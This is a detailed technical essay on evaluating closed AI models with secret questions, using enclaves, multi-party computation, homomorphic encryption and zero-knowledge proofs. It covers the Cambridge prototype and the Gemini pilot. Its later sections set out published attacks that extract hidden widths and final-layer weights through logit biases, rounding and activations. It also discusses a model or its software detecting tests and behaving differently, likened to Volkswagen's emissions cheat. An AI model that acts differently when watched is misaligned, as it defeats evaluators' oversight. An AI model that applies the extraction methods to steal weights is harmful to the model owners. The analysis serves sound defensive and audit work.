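A customer who receives a dangerous answer from a high-scoring model could give the regulator this record as evidence. The log can also expose a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result. If the auditor loads its questions only into enclaves that publish every result, anyone can count the attempts.

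The team built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU. To save memory, they compressed the model to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU, ToxicChat (which checks for toxic answers) and a summarising test. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

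| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary quality (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

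In their introduction and conclusion, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU. That figure is wrong for the enclave because it compares the GPU's price of $0.12 with $2.61, the price on a processor with no enclave. The enclave's price is $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's.

Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave roughly doubles the price compared with the same four cores outside it, largely because Nitro needs a bigger machine. The earlier estimate of $1,500 for ten million tokens assumed a price of $1 an hour. The paper's hourly price is less than half that, which brings the cost down to $580. The team expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, and later measurements of those enclaves suggest it would be lower still.

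The enclave doesn't seem to have changed the scores. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the compressed model's three MMLU scores could easily differ by chance. The score on the GPU is higher because that run used the uncompressed model and allowed longer texts.

That difference exposes a weakness in the design. If a model is too big for the audit enclave, the company may have a compressed copy audited and offer customers the original. An enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's score as a valid approximation, but in their table the compressed model gets about 51% on MMLU and the full one 59%. Toxic answers differ by only one in 500 between the enclave and the GPU, which is reassuring for this model and this test. For another model, compression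 might weaken or strengthen the refusals, and the signature wouldn't show which.

### The Gemini pilot, 2026

Google DeepMind announced the third trial, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 27 August 2026. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated the model first, using questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then evaluated it with its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

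MLCommons' questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how models respond to prompts about potential harms. Trask and colleagues write that these questions belonged to a reserve that no model had processed, and that the people who supplied them worked under strict confidentiality terms. The questions were therefore unlikely to have leaked before the test, which an enclave alone can't guarantee.

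The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100. Google sent the weights into the enclave, where Google's own model server exchanged data with the other software through a channel internal to the machine. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, and its staff judged the answers. OpenMined says Google could not see the questions or the answers.

In the general design, the enclave calculates a score and releases only totals, but in this case AVERI received the full answers. This let people review doubtful cases instead of trusting an automatic grader. It probably did Google little harm, since any customer can get text out of Gemini.

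The pilot's main achievement was organisational. Google's lawyers, security staff and engineers agreed to load a commercial model onto the same machine as outsiders' software, and two evaluators agreed to load questions that would be expensive to replace. Anthropic and the British institute had not gone that far in 2024.

The "world's first" claim needs some qualification. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI on private data without the data leaving the institution that holds it. MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space, which also hosted the Gemini test. The Gemini test was new because it used a large company's language model and a closed benchmark.

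The label "frontier-class" is generous too. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the model to 17 June 2025, more than a year before Google announced the pilot. The model also fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so if each weight takes two bytes, it has fewer than 40 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive, and here the choice of hardware revealed an upper limit on that size.

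#### What the paper leaves out

Trask and colleagues report that the test ran but give no scores, so the paper doesn't show how safe Gemini is. They also don't give the number of questions, the running time, the exact version of the model or a hash of its weights. Their figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from this test. OpenMined refers readers to separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons for details of the pilots, but a technical report on an evaluation should contain the result.

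AVERI could have kept the questions secret and still published the share of dangerous answers in each category, along with the number of questions behind it. Perhaps the partners only meant to test the technology, but then the claim that they evaluated the model needs more support than they gave it.

The paper says that the bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code reviews, not computation. That is plausible, but the evidence it cites is the 2024 trial. A record of how many weeks Google and AVERI spent on contracts would have been more useful to the next evaluator than another estimate of computing overhead.

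#### How much Google could have seen

The most serious of the security gaps the paper reports concerns the method for approving hidden code. To use the allow-list, Google would have had to rebuild Gemini's inference code from functions in open-source libraries. The team decided this was too much engineering for the project, so some of Google's code ran without inspection or an allow-list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

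AVERI therefore had to trust that this code would not pass on its questions. The enclave protects its contents from outside access, but Google's code ran inside it. A strict block on outgoing connections would limit what the code could leak, as long as the block covered every program in the enclave.

Another gap is that outsiders can't reproduce builds of the operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google does publish the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders validate the build process.

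Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The argument that only collusion with the chip maker could break an enclave assumes that the evaluator can trust the software inside and check the report independently. Neither was fully true in this pilot, so Google might have been able to break the enclave without help from Intel or NVIDIA, even without opening the machine.

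There is no sign that Google tried anything like this, and doing so would have risked a scandal for the sake of questions about a small, ageing model. The pilot protected the questions well against accidental logging but much less well against deliberate action by Google, so the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" overstates the protection.

All the published descriptions come from participants. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. The others are from OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute.

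Most of these gaps have obvious remedies. The next test could run in another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the report. A neutral engineer could read the code that the evaluator is not allowed to see. A public body could also hold both sides' secrets, as in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, where the agency tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. This needs no redacted code, but the owner has to trust the agency, and a company may not want to trust it with its best model.

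### What a good score on a secret test means

If the questions stayed secret before and during the test, the model can't have memorised them, but a good score could still have several other explanations.

The company may have prepared for the type of question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* distinguishes hiding the particular questions from hiding the distribution the evaluator draws them from. A company that knows the distribution can still exploit it when the questions are new. For example, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language, alongside 12,000 private ones for the official test. A company can train on the practice prompts until its model handles that style of question well.

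Some of that training will make the model safer in general, which is the purpose of the practice prompts, but nobody can tell from the score how much. The Singapore questions may be the better test of this, because Google probably had fewer examples of them to train on. An evaluator could also write a few hundred questions in a completely different style and see whether the rate of dangerous answers jumps.

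The questions may also be poor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reports that roughly half of the benchmarks it reviewed test abstract qualities such as "harmlessness" without a clear, agreed definition, and that 38% reuse material from existing tests. Outside critics can't find such faults if the questions are secret. MLCommons acknowledges that experts wrote its own benchmark's prompts to be clear-cut, so they don't come from real users, and that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. It also warns of considerable variance in the results.

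### Whether customers get the same model

A company that wanted a better score could load a more cautious model into the enclave than the one it sells. Attestation alone doesn't prevent this. It can show which weights the enclave used, but the evaluator needs something to compare them with. Google's paper gives no hash, and ordinary Gemini customers couldn't check one if it did.

The Cambridge design solves this for the weights, but it requires running the whole commercial service in enclaves. Apple already does something similar for its own AI service, so this requirement isn't prohibitive. To support a claim about the product customers use, the hash would also have to cover the product's standing instructions, its filters and any router. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* says the benchmark can test both a bare model and a complete system with its safeguards. The two can score very differently,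 and Trask and colleagues don't say which one AVERI tested.

Evaluators can do a rougher check without the company's help. They write extra questions in the same style as the secret ones, ask them of the model in the enclave, and later ask them again through the public service. If 5% of the answers are dangerous in both places and evaluators ask 1,000 questions in each, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gap of three points would be hard to explain by chance. The company sees the extra questions once they reach the public service, so evaluators can't reuse them. The result also no longer applies once the company updates its product.

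The same model can behave differently when it is evaluated in an enclave than when it serves customers. If a company uses an enclave only for evaluations, its software can detect a test from its surroundings, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The model may also detect a test from the questions. Running customers' requests in the same kind of enclave removes only the first clue.

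An evaluator would probably have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it recognises a test. The think tank Pour Demain has designed an enclave that allows this. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that the evaluator can record and alter activations, follow gradients and see which specialised parts of the model handle each token, while the system restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. Pour Demain has tried it on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, so no owner has yet had to decide how much of this access to allow to a secret model.

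## Using cryptography in place of trusted hardware

In Google's pilot, the safety of the evaluator's questions depended on the security of the chip that processed them and the building that housed it. Cryptographic methods can run on ordinary processors because the other side's machines never hold the secret in readable form. These methods need far more computing than an enclave, and each does only part of what an enclave does.

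| Method | Can the owner read the questions? | Can the evaluator read the weights? | Does it show which model answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | No | No | Not by itself |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes, if the owner committed to the weights beforehand |

No single method both hides the questions and proves which model answered them.

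### Splitting numbers between machines

Suppose three AI companies want to publish the total number of times their agents escaped a test environment last year, but none wants to reveal its own count. The counts are 12, 30 and 5. The companies agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each company splits its count into three pieces by picking two at random and choosing the third so that the pieces add up to the count. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two companies.

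| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 71 | 58 | 83 | 12 |
| B's count | 44 | 9 | 77 | 30 |
| C's count | 90 | 36 | 79 | 5 |
| Sum of the column | 5 | 3 | 39 | 47 |

Each company adds up its column and announces the sum, and the three sums give the total, 47. B learns nothing about A's count from the 58 it received, because that piece is just a random number. (B and C together could still subtract their own counts from the total, which no encryption can prevent.)

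Multiplication is harder. Suppose two machines hold pieces of an input x = x₁ + x₂ and of a weight w = w₁ + w₂. The product is

xw = x₁w₁ + x₁w₂ + x₂w₁ + x₂w₂

The two middle terms each need a number from both machines, and sending those numbers would give away the secrets. The usual solution is to hand the machines pieces of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab before the calculation starts. The machines then reveal the differences d = x − a and e = w − b, which disclose nothing because nobody knows a or b, and use

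xw = ab + db + ea + de

With x = 7, w = 6, a = 13 and b = 24, the differences are d = −6 and e = −18, and the product xw is 312 − 144 − 234 + 108 = 42. Each machine can compute its own piece of this sum only after the machines exchange d and e. One exchange can cover all the multiplications in a layer.

Other steps need many exchanges. Some models replace negative numbers with zero, but a random piece of a number doesn't show whether the whole number is negative, so the machines may have to compare the number with zero bit by bit. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, also appears inside every layer and needs exponentials, a division, and usually a search for the largest score.

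In an evaluation, the owner would split the model's weights between two servers, the evaluator would split the questions the same way, and each would run one of the servers. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They note that the model's architecture and the length of the text usually stay visible. The designers of 55 systems assumed that every participant follows the protocol, even if some try to learn the hidden data from what they receive. That assumption places a lot of trust in a company under audit. Even a protocol that detects tampering would not reveal whether the company had split the weights of a different model.

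### Calculating on encrypted questions

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts the questions, the owner runs the model on the encrypted questions, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. The owner's server usually uses unencrypted weights, as in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025). The weights never leave the owner, and no third party takes part.

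A toy version shows how anyone can calculate on numbers they can't read. The evaluator picks a secret key, 1001. To encrypt a digit, the evaluator adds a small random multiple of 10, called noise, and a large random multiple of 1001. To decrypt, the evaluator takes the remainder after dividing by 1001 and keeps its last digit. So 3 might become 57,080 (57 × 1001 + 20 + 3), and 4 might become 31,045 (31 × 1001 + 10 + 4). The owner adds or multiplies the encrypted numbers without knowing the key.

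| What the owner calculates | Remainder | Decrypted digit | Correct last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 4 | 322 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 × 4 × 3 | 399 | 9 | 6 |

The last answer is wrong because multiplication made the noise too big. The remainder should have been 7,406, which is larger than the key. Real schemes use very large numbers to leave more room for noise. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text from encrypted prompts, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up to 29 megabytes.

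A language model does so many multiplications in a row that the ciphertext still runs out of room for more. The server then has to refresh the ciphertext in a process called bootstrapping. Roughly, it runs the decryption algorithm while the data stays encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same number with room for more multiplications.

Softmax is hard to compute under encryption because it requires exponentials and division, and the server can only add and multiply. A common substitute for the exponential is eˣ ≈ (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight squarings in a row. For x = −5 it gives 0.0064 instead of 0.0067. More squarings would make it more accurate but leave fewer multiplications for later steps.

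*MOAI* (2026) gives GPU times for one token passing through one layer of LLaMA-3-8B. The listed steps add up to about 24 seconds, so all 32 layers would take about 13 minutes. Multiplying by the weights takes 18 seconds and bootstrapping takes 3.4, so softmax is not the slowest step for a single token. Softmax takes up more of the time in long texts, where the model scores each token against all the earlier ones.

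THEMIS, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), may have the fastest published run. It put a 128-token prompt through all the layers of Llama-3-8B on one H100 about 4.5 times as fast as an earlier system, THOR, which took 1,652 seconds. THEMIS therefore takes roughly six minutes for one pass through the model, which produces one token of the answer.

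### Proving which model answered

In a zero-knowledge scheme, the owner first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, the commitment is a short string that fixes every weight, and random numbers mixed into it stop anyone from using it to test guesses about the weights. Later, the owner runs the model normally and produces a proof that the committed weights gave these answers to these questions. The proof can also cover the scoring, so the owner could prove, for example, that the committed model refused 94% of a stated set of questions. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, even years later.

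Checking a calculation takes much less computation than repeating it because the checker tests it at random points. Suppose somebody claims that the matrices A and B multiply to C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, calculates Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. Proof systems apply similar tests to committed numbers that the checker never sees. They usually derive the random choices from a hash of the commitments, so the owner can't pick ones that would hide an error.

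Somebody has to run the model on the unencrypted questions, and that is normally the model's owner. An evaluator can send new questions after the owner has committed to the weights, so that the owner can't train on them first. But the owner has then seen the questions, so the evaluator can't reuse them.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model's owner could prove its score on public test data while keeping the weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues, who built the Cambridge prototype, describe that approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) also proved that the weights came from training on a dataset the owner had cryptographically committed to, so that outsiders could check whether the dataset contained a copyrighted work. It handled image classifiers and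 simple recommender systems. TRUCE (2024), a system for private benchmarking, was designed for tests whose questions must stay secret. Its developers called the overhead negligible when it used enclaves and tractable when it used cryptography.

### How much faster proofs have become

*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from LLaMA-2-13B would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token. Newer systems prove all the tokens together once the reply is complete.

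Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced the largest of these, FlashProve, in November. One of FlashProve's aims is to let customers detect whether a routing service or an attacker has substituted another model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for open-weight models in the same month. The older figures below are for zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

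| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, 17 billion active per token) |
| Time to prove | 388 s for one inference | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 59 s for one 1,024-token request, or 224 s for 24 |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 19 s | 17–21 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

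Proving a response still takes far more computing than generating it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, or 94 times when the ordinary system was busiest. The commitment takes another 39 minutes but covers about 16 million requests. One H100 could prove 10,000 requests in about 26 hours at the batch speed reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes.

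FlashProve's default setting suits multiple-choice questions better than long answers. According to Solberg, a proof in this setting checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. This option doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and the point where it stops, for up to 16,384 tokens. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely.

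Users also have to trust the software. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and to write a slow reference checker. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### What hiding the questions costs

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can't be applied after a model has replied, because the hidden calculation has to produce the reply. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run with full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, apart from one that uses only a few of its weights for each token. They collected published figures on the resources needed to run models of 7 to 13 billion weights this way and projected them to 70 billion.

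| System | Set-up | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Projected time at 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers with GPUs, using keys prepared in advance | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 27 min |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, combining both methods | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 2.3 h |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, 32 questions at once | 52 s | Not given | 7.6 min |

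These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. For example, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee at about eight minutes per token instead of fourteen. Das and colleagues could fairly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. Test conditions also tend to be favorable. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer two-server system, estimates its speed over a long-distance network with a delay of 4 milliseconds, much less than the delay between London and California.

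Even a modest test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions on a 13-billion-weight model would take 4.4 days to compute with SIGMA, the fastest system in the table, and the servers would exchange 190 terabytes. The servers would also need 4.2 petabytes of keys, which would take 41 days to arrive over the 9.4-gigabit connection that Das and colleagues assume. An enclave is still the only practical choice for putting secret questions to a large model.

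### When the arithmetic changes the model

Evaluators using these methods often test a slightly different model from the one customers use. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the model's calculations, 14 change its architecture and only 7 run it exactly.

A related problem for proof systems is that they need exact equations, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds at every step. The rounding also depends on the order of the operations. Developers therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

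A different token early in a reply can change everything after it, so many replies will not match word for word, though the effect on a score may be small. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg's whole-number versions came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But neither test measures refusals, and a small rounding difference could change whether a model refuses when it is about equally likely to refuse or answer. Before relying on a proved safety score, an evaluator should ask both versions a few hundred expendable questions and compare the refusals. Alternatively, the company could serve customers the whole-number version.

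In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider runs its normal software instead of the substitute, records the intermediate values and afterwards proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct within a rounding tolerance. By default, however, the provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving. The largest whole-model test of the proof in Song's summary used a model with 4 billion weights, and the argument that the fastest version hides everything is unfinished.

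### Where cryptography is worth the cost

**Small classifiers.** Companies use small models to filter prompts and answers, and an outsider may want to test one with secret examples. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured 72 to 131 milliseconds for a very small neural network split between two parties, not counting network delays. The amount of communication depends heavily on what has to stay secret. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), hiding the drug, the protein and the weights took 90 rounds of messages and 41.5 megabytes per prediction, while hiding only the drug, with a model designed for the purpose, took 37 rounds and 0.5 megabytes. Proofs are also manageable at this size. *NanoZK* (2026) proved one block of a small neural network in 6.3 seconds, and the proof took 22 milliseconds to check.

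In a spot check, the owner could commit to all 10,000 answers in a test, after which the evaluator would pick 100 at random for the owner to prove. Proving them with FlashProve would take about 19 minutes on one H100. If 5% of the answers came from another model, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. But a company trying to hide dangerous answers would need to replace only those. If there were ten, a sample of 100 would miss them all about 90% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at catching wholesale substitution, but they can't reliably confirm a very low reported rate of dangerous answers.

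**Linking two datasets.** Suppose a health service wants to know how many of its patients appear among the users whose conversations an AI company has flagged for self-harm. Each side converts every email address to a number x and raises it to a secret power, a or b, keeping only the remainder after division by an agreed large prime. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. Because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, matching addresses produce matching numbers. If the company shuffles the health service's numbers before returning them, the health service learns how many match but not which. The secret powers stop either side from testing guessed addresses on its own, as it could if they exchanged ordinary hashes. Ordinary computers can do this for millions of records, since no language model is involved.

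When the questions can be public but the labels can't, cryptography can be limited to the final scoring. For example, a company might hold its filter's decisions on 10,000 public messages while an evaluator holds experts' judgments of the same messages. The two sides can split only these yes-or-no values into secret shares and calculate how many harmful messages the filter missed. This takes one multiplication per message, compared with billions for each token of a language model's answer.

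### Combining cryptography with enclaves

An evaluator can use an enclave to keep the questions secret and zero-knowledge proofs to protect the score. The enclave runs the model and also produces proofs for a random sample of the answers. If someone breaks the chip, the questions may leak, but forged answers from another model would fail the proofs. This would address the worst consequence of a stolen attestation key. It would take some extra GPU time, and the enclave would need enough memory for the prover, which is about 290 gigabytes for FlashProve.

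Two enclaves from different manufacturers could also run a multi-party computation, each holding only one piece of every secret. An attacker would then have to break both machines to learn anything, whereas breaking either one is enough when each has a complete copy. The machines could be placed next to each other, so exchanging gigabytes of messages would be less of a problem, but the model would still take many seconds per token.

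Hiding the questions from the company can also make it easier to check that it ran the right model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) treats privacy and verification as separate problems but uses private inference to provide verification with little extra computation. For example, an evaluator could mix in questions whose correct outputs are known from an earlier audited run. A company that can't read the questions can't tell which ones are checks, so it would have to run the right model on nearly all of them to be safe from detection.

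## Checking results before they leave

Enclaves and encryption protect a calculation while it runs, but somebody has to be able to read the result. If a researcher asks for the average age of a group of users that has only one member, the answer is that person's age, however well the system hid everything else. Results can reveal facts about a model in the same way. An output check looks for such leaks before the researcher receives anything.

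### A procedure

1. Before the code runs, both sides agree on the exact form of the result, such as a single score or a table with fixed age bands.
2. They limit the size of each result and the number of results.
3. Software tests every result against rules that both sides can read.
4. A trained person reviews whatever the software can't settle. If the data are about people, a second person reviews it independently.
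5. The system logs the code, the result, the decision and the reason, and compares each new result with those already released.

The limits in step 2 cap how much information can leak, even if the researcher's code is malicious. A model's accuracy on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, so one score carries at most log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3, bits of information. A thousand such scores carry less than 2 kilobytes, far too little for the weights of a language model. But 20 scores could carry a 256-bit encryption key, so the owner still has to review the code. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports the same weakness in checks on a model server's responses. Those checks can slow the theft of a whole model but can't stop small secrets from leaking.

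The log matters because leaks build up. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), each query in an attempt to copy a model can look plausible, and the suspicious pattern may appear only across many queries.

### What token probabilities reveal

A language model's last step multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights, W, to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, h, which many companies keep secret. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest LLaMA model, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

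Because of this, every list of logits is a mixture of the same h fixed lists, the columns of W. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and gives these logits:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Row C is five times row A minus twice row B. If every further prompt also produces a row that is a combination of A and B, the model's width is two.

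Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure real models. They put the logits for n prompts into a matrix Q = WH, where W is the final layer and H holds the activations for each prompt. The rank of Q, the number of independent lists in it, can't exceed h and in practice reaches h once n is large enough. Because rounding errors obscure the rank, they looked for a sharp drop in Q's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. The same calculation also gives W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

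No commercial service was known to return all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens. With a large bias, an attacker could push any four tokens into the top five, next to a reference token. Repeating this across the vocabulary revealed every logit relative to that of the reference token.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

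Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak independently and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, about 4,096. This figure is partly a guess. Their singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, and they rounded down because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted data would have made the figure too high. But Carlini and colleagues measured the width of another OpenAI model, babbage-002, as 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

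OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that hiding the probabilities would raise the cost of mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $512 to $16,384 if users could still set biases. Removing the option to set biases would stop the known attacks, but customers use it to block unwanted words.

A newer attack needs to see only the chosen token. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, exploit the wider spacing of floating-point numbers above each power of two than below it. They add biases that push two logits across such a boundary, and the winning token shows how the computer rounded the sums. Under stated conditions, at most 52 queries reveal both logits exactly. They also extracted the complete final layer of a small model, a 512-by-64 matrix, again multiplied by an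 unknown matrix. The attack works only if users can set biases and the service always picks the highest-scoring token. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases prevented the leak.

An evaluator rarely needs any of this access. If a study measures how likely a specified answer is, the server can calculate that probability and return only that number. If a study needs logits for 20 tokens, the owner can fix the same 20 for every prompt. Each prompt then gives only 20 numbers, so the rank of the matrix can't exceed 20, whatever the model's width. The limit must cover all requests together, or a researcher could ask for the next 20 tokens and join the tables.

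Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak shouldn't be treated as a flaw, because outsiders can use it to detect changes to a company's model. If the logits change but remain mixtures of the same fixed lists, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the lists change, it has retrained the final layer too. An auditor could use this to test whether customers still get the model that passed an evaluation.

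This is a good argument about the width, since Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer and no obvious way to extend their attack to other layers. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses probabilities to recover hidden prompts, which in a commercial product could be the company's standing instructions. The auditor's comparison could run in an enclave that returns only "same" or "different".

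### Why the size of a file doesn't measure the leak

Saving the activations from all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, at 8,192 numbers each, takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 655 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. An owner who compared only the sizes might conclude that anything well below 140 gigabytes was safe.

A relatively small file can reveal a whole table of weights. Suppose one step in the model multiplies 8,192 numbers, x, by a table W to get 8,192 new numbers, y. A researcher who saves x and y for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens can solve y = Wx for W without altering anything inside the model. The saved numbers would take up 268 megabytes and expose all 67 million weights in that step, apart from rounding errors. By contrast, half a million copies of the activations for one token would take up 655 gigabytes and reveal no more than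 a single copy.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The attack targets a shortcut that speeds up cryptographic inference by showing the customer the activations in a random order. Guessing the order is infeasible, since a list of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. The attackers instead spent about $1 on queries to obtain lists with almost identical values, matched each number to its nearest neighbour, and then solved for the weights.

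Releasing only the outputs of a larger block may also be unsafe. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker chose a block's inputs and measured how its output curved as they changed. With sixteen such measurements, the attacker recovered the directions of the hidden weights with an average alignment of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

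Compression makes 140 gigabytes an even worse yardstick. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 1.15 bits per weight, a sixteenth of its normal size or slightly more. After further training, its score on the MMLU knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. At that ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would fit in about 9 gigabytes. They suggest such a model might shrink 160-fold, to less than 1 gigabyte, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals rather than on a working copy.

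Activations can also reveal the text that produced them, which matters if the prompts are private conversations or an evaluator's secret questions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tests defences by training a network to reconstruct the text from the activations for the text's last token. An owner could run the same test on a sample before releasing anything.

Processing the activations on the server and releasing only a trained probe is safer than releasing the activations, and releasing only the probe's accuracy is safer still. A simple probe that answers a yes-or-no question from one layer has about 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. It reveals the layer's width and the direction that separates the two answers, but it can't be used to reproduce the layer. The accuracy score reveals neither. If the owner releases only the score, other researchers can't check or reuse the probe,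 so the owner should keep it on the server and let them run it there.

### Ordinary answers as training data

Competitors can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The smallest of the three campaigns used over 150,000 exchanges.

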